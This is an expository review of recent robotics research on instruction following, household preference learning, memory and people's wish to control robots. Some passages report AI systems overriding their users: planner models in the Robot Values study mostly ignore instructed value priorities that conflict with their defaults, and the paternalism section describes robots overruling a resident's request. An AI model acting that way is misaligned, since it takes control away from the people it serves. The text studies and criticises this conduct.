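A policy may respond to some parts of a sentence and hardly at all to others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined this in two policies, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction in five ways: replacing words with synonyms, replacing words with more general terms ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions such as left and right, naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and deleting the instruction.

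To find where in a policy a change to the instruction takes effect, researchers ran the policy on the altered instruction while copying in internal signals from a run on the original. If copying the signals at one layer changes the error in the predicted movement, that layer carries information from the instruction.

Both policies reacted strongly to reversed directions and to an empty instruction, and only slightly to synonyms and general terms. An owner would want this, since "cup" and "mug" should usually lead to the same movement. But both also reacted weakly when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. If someone asks a robot like this for an object it can't see, it may well pick up whatever it usually picks up, when it should say that the object is missing.

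π0.5 was more sensitive to changes in the verb, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in the noun. The findings for π0.5 are less certain, though, because most of them rest on a fast approximation that matched exact measurements poorly for that policy. In the selected layers where Wulff and Cangelosi compared the two, the correlation was only 0.089 for π0.5, compared with 0.946 for GR00T N1.7.

The large effect of direction words is compatible with π0.5 so often taking the middle cup after the instruction "left". The two teams used differently trained versions of π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared every prediction with the original demonstration and never had the robot carry out the altered instruction. They measured whether a word changes the predicted movement, which it can do without sending the hand to the correct cup.

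Other faults in instruction-following have had less study. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) identifies the reverse of the vision shortcut, in which the instruction overrides what the robot sees. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, and finds that policies are consistently weak at following the second kind, even when designed to follow instructions better. The suspected cause is again the training data, where the movements change throughout a recording but the accompanying sentence names only the task. A robot that has learned to fetch a wine glass on request might still not follow an instruction to hold it by the bowl.

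### Putting a planner between the person and the policy

An agentic robot can avoid some of these problems because the policy never receives the owner's sentence. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (Galanti, Shah and Dao, 2026) describes Pigey, a planning layer built on top of existing skills. A general model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the real-robot trials) reads the request, looks at the scene, and issues one short step at a time, such as putting the red cup on the plate. It checks the result of each step before issuing the next.

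The team compared Pigey with π0.5 alone on 30 tabletop tasks, with five trials of each. When the request named an object and a destination, π0.5 succeeded 95% of the time. It scored 0% in five of the eight task categories, including those that involved general knowledge, a condition or several steps. It failed every time it was asked to put something that belongs in ratatouille on the plate, although it had moved the same eggplant to a plate in four of five trials when the request named it. In 86 of its 150 trials, the main error was going for a wrong or random object. Galanti and colleagues report that it made almost the same movements whether they asked for the vegetarian item, the dangerous one or everything except the cup.

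Pigey succeeded 90% to 100% of the time in every category. Galanti and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like missing skill is a failure to use skills the robot already has.

That is probably right for the eggplant, but the comparison slightly overstates the planning layer's contribution. Pigey normally uses a separate motion planner for rigid objects and π0.5 for soft objects, awkward spots and recovery from failed grasps. The motion planner is a conventional program with its own model for identifying objects, and it can't revert to a learned behavior because the name of the target is one of its inputs. Without Pigey, it already scored 90% on the general-knowledge tasks and 95% on the conditional ones. Pigey mainly added persistence and memory, which raised the score from 25% to 100% on tasks with several steps and from 0% to 90% on tasks where something blocked the way.

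So Pigey mostly avoids the vision shortcut rather than fixing it. When it does call π0.5, it is prompted to use short, concrete commands like those the policy was trained on, because extra description makes the policy perform worse. Requests that such commands can't express, such as how gently to hold something, would still be difficult. Each step also requires a call to a large commercial model, which costs money and slows the robot down.

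### Whether the planner itself obeys

A planning layer helps the owner only if the planner follows her instructions, and general models have default behaviors too. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten models that roboticists use, most of them small and openly available. They generated 8,707 household scenes, each with an image, some background and a list of possible next actions for the robot. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot can mop up before someone slips or try to comfort her.

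The team first asked each model to choose the most appropriate action. They then calculated a ranking of values from the choices, much as chess ratings are calculated from game results. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) ranked high across the models. Privacy and keeping sensitive information secure ranked low. Many households would agree with that order, but someone who lets a robot with a camera into her bedroom may want privacy ranked higher.

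Then the team told the models which value to put first. When that value matched the one behind a model's default choice, the model picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. This is weak evidence that it followed the instruction, because it already leaned that way. When the requested value conflicted with the default, the models picked a suitable action only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

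Some of these errors occurred because the models didn't recognise which action served which value. But Han and colleagues found that even when a model had correctly identified the value behind an action, the score was only 15.9% to 29.3%.

Good reasons to resist an instruction, especially one that puts safety second, don't explain much of the models' poor scores, because the team had already filtered out actions that overlooked a major safety concern. The test was artificial, though. The models chose from a list, in invented scenes, after a prompt about an abstract value. "Put privacy first" is vaguer than "don't go into the bathroom while I'm in there", and a model might well follow the second more reliably. The test also left out the largest commercial models, such as the one that ran Pigey, so it doesn't show that they would score as badly.

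Training does seem to reduce the fault. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on their scenes, its score in the conflicting cases rose from 18.0% to 77.8% on scenes it hadn't seen. An owner can't retrain her robot's planner like this, but its manufacturer can. Until it does, telling the robot to respect her privacy may make little difference.

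## Household preferences that general training data does not contain

Household requests leave out a lot, and even a robot that obeys every instruction has to decide the rest. *Inferring the Unspoken*, a 2026 paper by Xu, Yang and colleagues on wishes that people don't mention to robots, gives the example of "clean the kitchen". The request doesn't specify where things belong, what the robot must wash by hand or which job comes first, and people would answer these questions differently. They seldom spell out the answers, because speakers tend to omit whatever they expect the listener to fill in. A robot that arrived last week has only its general training, so it doesn't know what a husband of ten years would, such as how to wash the crystal glasses.

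### Why a general model gives the common answer

A model trained to predict what people do makes the fewest errors by favouring what most of them do. Suppose 80% of households put their wine glasses in the dishwasher. With no other information about the owner, the model's best guess is the dishwasher, which will be wrong for one owner in five. More data from other homes would make the 80% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show what this owner prefers.

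That is reasonable for a single guess, but a kitchen requires many, and as with clearing a room of toys, the odds of getting everything right shrink with each extra item. If the common answer has a 90% chance of suiting a household on each of 20 independent choices, it has only about a 12% chance of suiting the household on all of them. The true chance would be higher because tastes aren't really independent (someone who washes crystal by hand probably treats good knives the same way), but many owners would still find something to correct.

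### Kinds of preference

Most of the choices that a request leaves open are about where things go and the order, method and manner of the work. Some people keep eggs in the fridge and others in the pantry. Some wipe the surfaces before putting anything back, which is a preference about order. Washing a glass at the sink and lifting a mug by its handle are choices of method. Manner covers speed and force, such as how hard to press when wiping a wooden table.

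A robot can learn some household preferences more easily than others. It can learn where the eggs go by opening the fridge. To learn the order in which someone does a chore, it has to watch the whole chore, and a camera records very little about how hard someone presses.

Language models first proved useful for working out where things go. Earlier tidying robots needed a person to name a place for every object, averaged many users' habits, or drew on large collections of other people's choices. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) needed only a few typed examples. If a user types that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts go in the closet, a language model can summarise this as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet" and apply the rule to a beige shirt.

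On 96 written scenarios, this method chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects. The same model scored 45.6% when it relied on common sense alone, and guessing at random would score about 30%. Writing down the rule seems to matter, because a version that went straight from the examples to the new objects scored 78.5%. A real robot then put away 85.0% of objects correctly. Its errors came from locating, recognising and handling objects, and none came from the rules.

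TidyBot's user had to supply the examples before the robot began. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) tests whether a robot can use what it was told earlier. The user describes a preference or routine once, then later refers to it so briefly that the robot has to remember the description to understand the request. Other work studies preferences about how a robot does a task, where a correct rule isn't enough if the policy doesn't act on it.

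### Finishing the task without satisfying the preference

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds 37 preferences to LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that researchers also used to study the vision shortcut. The preferences affect how the robot reaches a task's goal but not the goal itself, and they come in three kinds. Motion preferences concern the path, such as moving slowly or keeping away from the stove. Skill preferences concern a single step, such as lifting a mug by its handle. User profiles describe a taste, such as a liking for dairy products, and the robot has to choose objects that match it.

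The test gives two scores. One is the ordinary success rate, and the other is preference satisfaction:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_n\, d_n$$

Here $g_n$ is 1 if the robot finished the task on attempt $n$ and 0 if it didn't, and $d_n$ is a label of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well the robot met the preference. A robot that stops before finishing the task gets no credit for having moved slowly.

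Li and colleagues first tested six existing VLAs without training them on preferences, but stated the preference explicitly in the prompt. π0.5 performed best, and the table shows its satisfaction scores before and after training.

| π0.5 | Motion | Skill | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 24.4% | 25.0% | 19.1% |
| After training, familiar layouts | 85.4% | 76.7% | 85.2% |
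| After training, new layouts | 43.4% | 26.9% | 20.6% |

The robot was doing the chore competently in its usual way. It finished every skill-preference task, so the 25.0% in the first row is exactly the score it would get if every attempt earned the second-lowest label. It doesn't mean that the robot followed one skill preference in four. The motion score fits the same pattern, with a success rate of 97.5%.

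The user profiles are less informative because, for this kind of preference, the test doesn't really separate task success from preference satisfaction. Before training, each of the six policies had the same score for both, apparently because choosing the wrong object counted as failing the task.

Training on demonstrations greatly improved performance in familiar layouts, but it took far more recordings and computing power than an owner could provide. The tasks averaged over 100 recordings each, and the training ran on eight graphics processors. With about 2,250 demonstrations, spreading them over five layouts worked better than concentrating them on two. Adding recordings of the same scenes without the preference also helped, probably because the policy could then separate the effect of the preference from the usual behavior in that scene. More data improved performance in new layouts,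 but performance stayed low when the task was also new.

Teaching a preference can also damage other abilities. After training on ordinary tasks first and then on preferences, π0.5 finished only 52.3% of the tasks that came without a preference. Training on both together kept that figure at 91.0%, but the model then satisfied motion preferences only 66.1% of the time, about 19 points lower than with preference training alone.

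Conflicting requests made the robot worse at both completing tasks and following preferences. When π0.5 was given two preferences it couldn't satisfy together, its success rate fell from 73.0% to 66.0% and its satisfaction score from 63.4% to 47.8%, even though the scoring counted whichever preference it came closer to meeting. It didn't consistently follow one preference over the other. When a preference was incompatible with the task itself, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%.

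Li and colleagues count completing the task as the right answer in such cases, which is debatable. Someone who says "clear the table, but don't touch the crystal" would presumably rather find the table half cleared than have the crystal touched. The test also gives the robot no chance to notice the conflict and ask about it.

### A bit more firmly than before

Force and speed are hard to put into words because they vary continuously. "Firmly" covers a range of pressures, and "a bit more firmly" depends on what the robot did last time. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, give the language model a dial to turn instead of having it produce the movement. A network reduces each recorded movement to a single number $z$, and training arranges these numbers so that

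$$|z_i - z_j| \approx \beta\, d(\xi_i, \xi_j)$$

where $d(\xi_i, \xi_j)$ measures how much movements $i$ and $j$ differ and $\beta$ is a constant. Equal steps along the dial should therefore produce roughly equal changes in the movement.

People only need to label the two ends of the dial. For example, 0 might be the loosest way to fold a shirt and 1 the tightest. If the last fold was at 0.5 and someone says "slightly tighter," the language model chooses a number around 0.6 or 0.7, and the policy folds at that setting.

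Robledo and colleagues tested the dial method on wiping a table in simulation and on folding a T-shirt with a real robot arm. It came closest to the requested style in both tasks. A policy that took the words directly did about as well only when its training data had a label for every style. When the request was "a bit more loosely than before" several times in a row, the dial method loosened the fold step by step, while the comparison policies soon began repeating the same fold.

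The evidence for TacStyle is still thin, because a second language model wrote the requests and nobody has tried the method on an owner's own phrasing. The dial has only one dimension, so it can't handle "firmly but slowly". The developers' prompt defines "slightly" as 10% to 20% of the range, so an owner with a different idea of "slightly" would have to repeat herself. Owners still have to tell the robot what they want, although TacStyle makes this easier.

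### A robot that watches and remembers

The strongest objection to the argument from preferences is that she shouldn't need to convey them. A robot in her home can see where she puts things and how she washes her glasses, and with a good memory it could infer her preferences.

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that learns which jobs a person wants help with. It watches her for some days and estimates the physical and mental demands of the tasks she does herself and of those she asks the robot to do. If she usually asks for help with heavy things, the robot might respond to a vague "give me a hand" beside the laundry basket by offering to carry it. The system scores each possible task on how well it fits the situation and how well it fits her past requests, multiplies the two scores, and suggests the tasks with the highest products, leaving the final choice to her.

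Xu and colleagues tested this inference in simulated homes, using 290 preferences. A model gets three recordings of a person's behaviour that mix several habits, then a brief request in a different room, and has to work out which habit applies. The main experiments group placement and method preferences together and treat order preferences separately.

Acting on a preference was much easier than discovering it. In the tests on placement and method, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced plans that differed from the correct one by an average of 6.07 steps, out of about 16, when it worked straight from the recordings. The difference fell to 2.41 steps when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and to 0.14 when Xu and colleagues gave it the correct preference. In the tests on order, the plans contained many errors even with the correct preference, so long sequences remain a separate problem.

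Given a perfect written log of what the person did, GPT-5.5 identified 92.5% of the preferences about placement and method, and 78.0% of those about order. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to work from video, identified 63.3% and 52.1%, respectively. A home robot would also have to work from video, and it would have to find the three relevant recordings among months of others, whereas Xu and colleagues supplied them.

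Better video models will probably close much of that gap, so the objection is largely right about habits the robot can see a person repeat. An owner who always puts her eggs in the pantry shouldn't have to mention it. The objection is weaker on a robot's first day in a home. It fails when her past behaviour doesn't show what the robot should do, such as when she wants an exception tonight, hasn't made up her mind or disagrees with the person she lives with.

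### A new household

On its first day in a home, a robot has no history to learn from, so it has to guess what most people would want. It is unclear how often that guess would be right. Without any recordings, GPT-5.5 identified 82.0% of the preferences about placement and method in Xu and colleagues' study, whereas TidyBot's language model placed 45.6% of objects correctly by common sense. GPT-5.5 is a much newer model, but the choice of preferences probably affected the results too. Neither team took its preferences from a survey of real homes, so neither figure shows how many owners a generic robot would satisfy.

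Common sense helped very little with order. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 18.7% without recordings and 78.0% with three. This suggests that a robot would often get the order wrong on its first day, but that a few examples could make it much more accurate within the first month.

Looking in the cupboards would help as well, but some situations come up too rarely to leave examples, such as a guest with an allergy or a vase the owner has just inherited. Behaviour can also mislead the robot. If the dishwasher is broken during the robot's first week, the robot will see her wash everything by hand and may conclude that she prefers to. PARAssist has a similar problem because it treats the jobs a person does herself as jobs she would rather keep, when she may not have thought to ask for help.

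### A changed mind, or just tonight

People's preferences also change, and a robot that has learned the old ones has to notice. Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, tested this with a smart-home assistant, which controls lights and heaters but has the same problem as a robot. For a vague request such as "movie night", it estimates the probability that the user wants a device switched on from similar requests in the past:

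$$P = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = s_i^{3}\, e^{-0.1\,t_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the device was on after past request $i$ and 0 if it was off, $s_i$ is how similar that request was to the current one, and $t_i$ is how many days ago it happened. A week-old request counts about half as much as one from today.

Suppose a dishwashing robot used the same formula, and its memory held the last ten evenings, all with the glasses washed at the sink. Tonight the owner tells it to use the dishwasher. Tomorrow the formula will give the sink a probability of about 85%, so the robot will use the sink again. That is right if tonight was an exception, but if she has changed her mind for good, she'll have to correct the robot again, and the dishwasher's probability will pass 50% only after four evenings of use in a row.

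A designer could make the memory fade faster. The robot would then accept real changes sooner, but it would also mistake more exceptions for changes. An exception and a lasting change look identical on the first evening, so no formula based on past behaviour can reliably distinguish them. The owner can tell the robot which one it is by adding "just for tonight" or "from now on".

Lim and colleagues tested their method on 30 simulated histories of eight requests each. It returned to the old preference after a temporary change 80% of the time, and it adopted every lasting change, after an average of 2.6 requests. A comparison system that retrieved past interactions and added them to the model's prompt returned to the old preference 10% of the time and adopted 30% of the lasting changes.

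These are good results, but they don't show that a robot with memory can do without instruction. The assistant learns from actions that the user has confirmed or corrected, and a correction is an instruction. A robot would depend on corrections even more once it took over a chore. If it does the dishes every night, it can no longer learn by watching how its owner washes her glasses.

Keeping the memory accurate is also difficult. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of digital assistants, follows one user whose tastes in food change over 20 tasks. An assistant that kept an edited summary crossed out spicy food and pork when she stopped liking them. One that searched old records did worse, mainly because it failed to retrieve facts it had stored. One user is weak evidence, but failing to retrieve a stored preference would be especially annoying in a robot, since the owner has already told it.

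A robot could sometimes anticipate a change in preference. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests conversational assistants, includes events that imply a new preference before the user has stated it. A robot might likewise guess that the parents of a crawling baby want the crystal on a higher shelf. But *HorizonBench* also cites psychological research showing that people partly construct their preferences when they have to choose. An owner who has never thought about how she wants the nursery arranged has no preference for the robot to discover until she decides.

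### Two residents who disagree

*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on personal robots assumes a single user. In a shared home, some apparent conflicts disappear if the robot can identify each person and their belongings. For example, it can wash one person's crystal by hand and put another's beer glasses in the dishwasher. Conflicts over things people share are harder to resolve.

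Civit and colleagues propose a method that weighs the residents' reasons. Each option begins with a score $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of the arguments for the option, subtracts the strengths of those against it to get $E$, and adjusts the score:

$$\sigma = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[8pt] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

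Suppose a couple share a set of crystal glasses, and washing them by hand and using the dishwasher both start at 0.5. She argues for washing by hand because the dishwasher clouds the crystal, with a strength of 0.8. He argues against it because it takes too long, with a strength of 0.6. Then $E$ is 0.2, and washing by hand rises to about 0.52. If no argument directly concerns the dishwasher, it stays at 0.5, and she gets her way. Swapping the two strengths lowers washing by hand to about 0.48, and he gets his way.

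This method lets the couple see why the robot acted as it did and add a new argument without retraining anything. But the outcome depends on the arguments' strengths, which somebody has to set. Civit and colleagues' example involves a caregiver and the person in their care, where it would matter a great deal if the caregiver's arguments always started out stronger.

*COMMET* (2025), a system for robots that people interrupt, covers what happens when another person gives the robot an order mid-task. It gives a general model five earlier cases and has it choose the response that best fits the user's preferences. For this to work, someone must already have decided which of the two people counts as the user.

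When a couple disagree about whether to wash the glasses in the sink or the dishwasher, a robot could try to infer whose preference to follow from who usually prevails. But if one partner has given way for years, that doesn't mean he agrees, and he may not want a robot to make the arrangement permanent. The couple might instead agree to use the sink at weekends and the dishwasher on weekdays. They would have to tell the robot this, because neither of them has done it before.

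## Why people value control over a robot for its own sake

Even if the robot always follows the couple's instruction to use the sink at weekends and the dishwasher on weekdays, they may still want to be able to overrule it. Mahadevan and colleagues assume without argument that people want this, but it is the hardest of their three reasons to test, because people who want control usually also expect it to bring a better result. An owner who steers the robot's hand towards her crystal may think she is less likely to break it than the robot is. Her control then has instrumental value, and she would lose interest in it once the robot became more careful than she is. It has intrinsic value only if she would want it even when it made the result no better, or slightly worse.

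Most studies of robots don't separate valuing control for its own sake from valuing it for its results. They measure how much control people feel they have and which robots they like. Some economists have come closer by testing whether people will give up money to keep the right to make a decision.

### Measuring the sense of agency

The obvious way to measure people's sense of agency is to ask them. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had people rate statements, including one about whether the robot's arm moved as if it was "obeying my will". Such a questionnaire measures people's considered judgement of control, not their immediate feeling.

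Psychologists try to measure this feeling with an effect called intentional binding. A person presses a key, which triggers an event after a short delay, and then estimates the delay. People tend to underestimate it when they caused the event themselves. If a light comes on half a second after she presses the key, she might estimate four-tenths of a second, and researchers would take the difference as a sign that she felt responsible. Other researchers have questioned whether this measure predicts anything about how people get on with a technology. Both of the main robot studies here relied on questionnaires.

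According to the comparator model, a leading theory of where the feeling of control comes from, people compare what they expected their action to do with what happened. A noticeable mismatch weakens the feeling.

### Four imagined robots

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine owning four versions of the same household robot. The participants rated each version on six items: control, intention, predictability, free will, decision making and responsibility. Yang and colleagues averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and fitted a model to them:

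$$S = 3.365 - 0.865\,A - 1.996\,T + 0.980\,AT$$

Here $S$ is the predicted sense of agency. $A$ is 1 if the robot acts autonomously and 0 if somebody steers it. $T$ is 1 if a third party programs or operates the robot and 0 if the user does. A fully autonomous robot counts as having a third party because its manufacturer wrote the program, so its predicted rating is 3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980, or about 1.5.

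| Robot | $A$ | $T$ | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| The user teaches it by demonstration, and it then acts alone | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The manufacturer programs it, and it acts alone | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A hired professional steers it remotely | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

Letting the robot act by itself lowers the score by 0.865 points when the user is in charge, but it makes almost no difference when a third party is in charge, because the last term in the formula offsets nearly all of the loss. The participants apparently cared more about being in charge themselves than about whether a person or a machine moved the arm.

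The bottom row describes roughly what 1X's remote experts do. For participants whose written comments showed trust in the third party, the model adds 1.250 points, which raises the professional's robot to 2.6, level with the one the user taught. The standard error of that increase is 0.368, so the true effect of trust could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to two points.

Yang and colleagues conclude that programming a robot "highly preserved" people's sense of agency, but that wording is too strong for a rating of 2.5, which is below the middle of the scale. The descriptions of the robots also differed in ways other than who wrote the program. The robot that learned from demonstrations came with a controller, so its owner could take over if she disliked what it was doing. The fully autonomous robot took commands but could also start chores nobody had asked for. Some of the one-point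 gap between their ratings may therefore come from the ability to interrupt the robot, or from a dislike of unrequested help.

All 21 participants were between 18 and 34, 18 were women, and nearly all had some college education. They watched a video and read descriptions rather than using a robot, so their ratings measure how much control young, educated people expect to feel. Living with the robots for a month could make them feel more or less control than they expected.

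### Wanting more control when more is at stake

The same participants then ranked the four robots for household tasks, six of which Yang and colleagues analysed. For watering plants and bringing in the mail, most people favoured one of the two robots that act alone. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with a sick mother, they most often ranked the robot they would steer themselves first. Some put the hired professional second because they wanted a human involved. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medication after surgery, the participants overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and put the fully autonomous one last.

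The high-risk rankings are better evidence for the first reason, the robots' limited abilities, than for the third. Yang and colleagues read them as a growing wish to preserve one's sense of agency as the risk rises, but people who want control only for the sake of the result would be expected to give the same rankings. One participant who wrote "I only trust myself here" was commenting on reliability. If a robot had prepared ten thousand safe snacks for children with allergies, the same person might gladly hand the job over.

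Answers about the easy tasks are better evidence that people value control for its own sake. One participant considered fetching the mail harmless but still wrote, "I won't prefer giving up entire autonomy". Another wouldn't trust a third party to water the plants "unless they too happened to be a plant person". When ranking robots for these tasks, more than a third of the participants raised worries about trust or security, often about a stranger seeing their packages or address. Privacy is separate from control, but the same arrangement can threaten both.

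### Sharing the controls

Each of Yang and colleagues' robots either waits for someone to steer it or moves on its own. Shared autonomy mixes the two, and Collier and colleagues tested it with a real arm. Their robot combined a command from a joystick with one from its own software:

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the person does all the steering, and with $\alpha = 1$ the software does. The formula set only the arm's direction. The joystick set its speed, and the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick.

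Suppose she pushes straight ahead while the software's route to the object is directly to the left. If both commands are equally strong, the arm veers 18 degrees from her direction at $\alpha = 0.25$, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. If she pushes along the software's route, the arm does not veer at any setting.

Twenty-four people used the arm to reach for a small can, without being told how much help they were getting. All four of their ratings of control fell as $\alpha$ rose. The arm took shorter paths with more help, and across the 120 rated attempts, longer paths were associated with a stronger sense of agency. The correlation was moderate (0.52) and had many exceptions, including some attempts with a lot of help that combined a nearly direct path with a rating above neutral.

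The comparator model may explain these exceptions. People tended to give low ratings when the arm moved at a large angle to their command, so someone already steering along the best route would have noticed little difference. Collier and colleagues also cite experiments outside robotics in which automation strengthened people's sense of agency. When software corrects a movement that would have missed, the result may match the person's intention better than their own steering would have.

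A robot can take over more of the work without making its user feel less in control, provided it does what she was trying to do. This is encouraging for designers, but it also means that feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control. At $\alpha = 1$, a user who pushes along the software's route may feel that she is steering, even though pushing right would not move the arm right.

In the second half of the experiment, participants could set $\alpha$ themselves with a dial while they picked up a bottle or a golf ball. The average setting was close to 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, around 1 in 20.3%, and 0 in only 4.7%. The dial started at 0.5, and participants didn't move it during the task in two-thirds of the trials, so the many settings near 0.5 may reflect the starting position more than a preference for equal shares. Still, participants chose almost full automation about four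 times as often as none, even though they had been told that speed didn't matter. They evidently wanted help, despite feeling less in control when they got more of it.

### People who need the robot to eat

Household robots are a convenience for most people, who could do the tasks themselves. Someone who can't lift a fork would need another person to feed her if she didn't have a robot.

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm fed pieces of fruit to ten people with limited mobility, most of them with spinal cord injuries. In the least autonomous version, the user chose whether the fork went in straight or tilted, which way the food came to the mouth, and when. In the other versions, the robot made one of those choices, sometimes with a deliberate mistake. Eight more people rated videos of an actor using the system.

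Neither group's ratings showed a statistically significant difference between the levels of autonomy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that more autonomy isn't always better. But with so few participants, a real preference in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The robot also recovered from each mistake after one try, and the team had tuned it so that any way the user chose to pick up the food would work. The ratings might have been different if the robot or the user had made real errors.

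The participants' comments are more informative. One wanted to give a single command, "and then I want the robot to decide everything else", though he also wanted to control the speed. He disliked having to approve each step. Another owned a robot arm with no automatic functions, and he said it would take him about 45 minutes to get one piece of fruit to his mouth with it. The average trial in the study took a minute and a half. Steering every movement himself arguably doesn't give him more control over his lunch if eating it takes that long.

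Several participants, including the man who wanted to give only one command, valued eating without another person's help. Delegating to a robot can thus give people more control over their own lives but less control over the robot. A questionnaire about the arm's movements would not measure the control they gain over their lives.

Collier and colleagues, however, cite a three-week trial in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm. Manual control took significantly more effort than full autonomy, but users were on average more satisfied with it at the end. They were pushing and reaching for objects, not eating, and a person may well enjoy mastering an arm for one purpose and find it exhausting for another.

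### Paying to keep a decision

An experiment with money can separate the wish for control from the wish for a good result more cleanly than any of these studies does. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The experimenters separately asked them how likely each person was to get it right. Someone who cared only about money would always bet on whoever she believed had the better chance.

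Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, but their stated beliefs implied that they should have done so only 56.4% of the time. Overconfidence alone can't explain the gap, because the 56.4% already reflects any overconfidence in their stated beliefs. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to keep control.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit to them. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* lists several experiments with similar findings, including one by Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in which people preferred to make a decision themselves rather than leave it to another person.

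Why people feel this way is less clear. *Don't patronize me!* suggests that people want to have had a hand in the outcome, and cites evidence that they dislike others interfering with what they earn. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tested three possible motives in France and Japan: independence from others, power and self-reliance. Subjects in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance had a significant effect.

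If people mainly dislike interference from others, a robot that works without a remote operator should satisfy them, and Yang and colleagues' participants did react strongly against third parties. If people want to rely on themselves, whether a robot satisfies them depends on whether they regard it as an extension of themselves or as somebody else doing the job. The people in the feeding study seem to have regarded it as an extension of themselves, since they described eating with the robot as doing it on their own. Someone who enjoys washing up may see the robot as somebody else doing the job, in which case no instruction to it will give her what she wants.

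These experiments are the best evidence that control has intrinsic value, but none of them involved housework. Betting on a quiz answer is brief, mildly exciting and tied to one's own ability, unlike a routine chore such as loading a dishwasher. People probably wouldn't pay the same premium for control over such a chore, and many would presumably pay to avoid the decision.

If a premium of about 8% to 15% did carry over, an owner might accept slightly worse results from a robot she controls, but not ruined dinners or 45 minutes for a piece of fruit.

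### Decisions made for the user's own good

Control also matters when a robot pursues an aim that its user doesn't share. Yang and colleagues discuss "robot-mediated paternalism", in which a robot acts in a way meant to benefit a user who is unaware of the aim or disagrees with it. For example, an older man might ask his robot for a slice of cake and be brought an apple because his daughter has set the robot to limit his sugar. The robot has put her judgement about his life ahead of his own, even though it has not failed at the task and may have perfect information about his tastes.

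A more capable robot wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only pursue the daughter's aim more effectively. The man needs actual control. Merely feeling in charge could even harm him if it kept him from noticing that the robot no longer brings cake.

This argument has limits, since few people would want a robot to obey someone who is confused and about to take her pills twice. Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, found that people weigh efficiency against dignity and human judgement when they consider what a robot should decide, and that their expectations depend on the stakes. But an intervention meant to protect someone can also be a mistake. The simulated robots that switched off the stove while a resident was frying dinner were presumably protecting her, but she would have had good reason to overrule them.

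Yang and colleagues add that older adults who feel more in control tend to have better physical health and wellbeing. They suggest that a robot that weakens this feeling might make its user worse off over time. This is plausible, but good health may also make people feel more in control, and none of these studies tracked robot users long enough to settle the question.

### What control costs

People often delegate dull work. Anyone who buys a dishwasher gives up control over how the plates get clean, usually without regret. The robot studies show the same thing. Participants in Yang and colleagues' study were happy to let a robot water the plants by itself.

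What people delegate also changes with circumstances. Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, followed six blind people who used a suitcase-shaped guide robot in a museum in repeated sessions over three weeks. When visitors blocked the way, participants could ask them to move or press a button to have the robot ask. When suitcases blocked the way, participants could move them themselves or have the robot ask for help. Over time, they increasingly let the robot speak in noisy or crowded places but kept acting for themselves in quieter ones.

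This evidence counts against the idea that people want to direct everything a robot does, but it is consistent with people wanting to choose when to direct it. The museum visitors used the robot's voice when it suited them and their own when it didn't. A robot that always spoke for them would have removed that choice. With only six participants, the pattern is tentative.

Giving instructions also takes attention and work. Collier and colleagues suspect that many of their participants left the dial alone because using it during the task was too much trouble. Participants in the feeding study agreed that the least autonomous version took more effort than the fully autonomous one, and automating one of the three steps didn't noticeably reduce that effort. For someone who operates a tablet by puffing into a tube, answering each extra question from the robot takes real effort.

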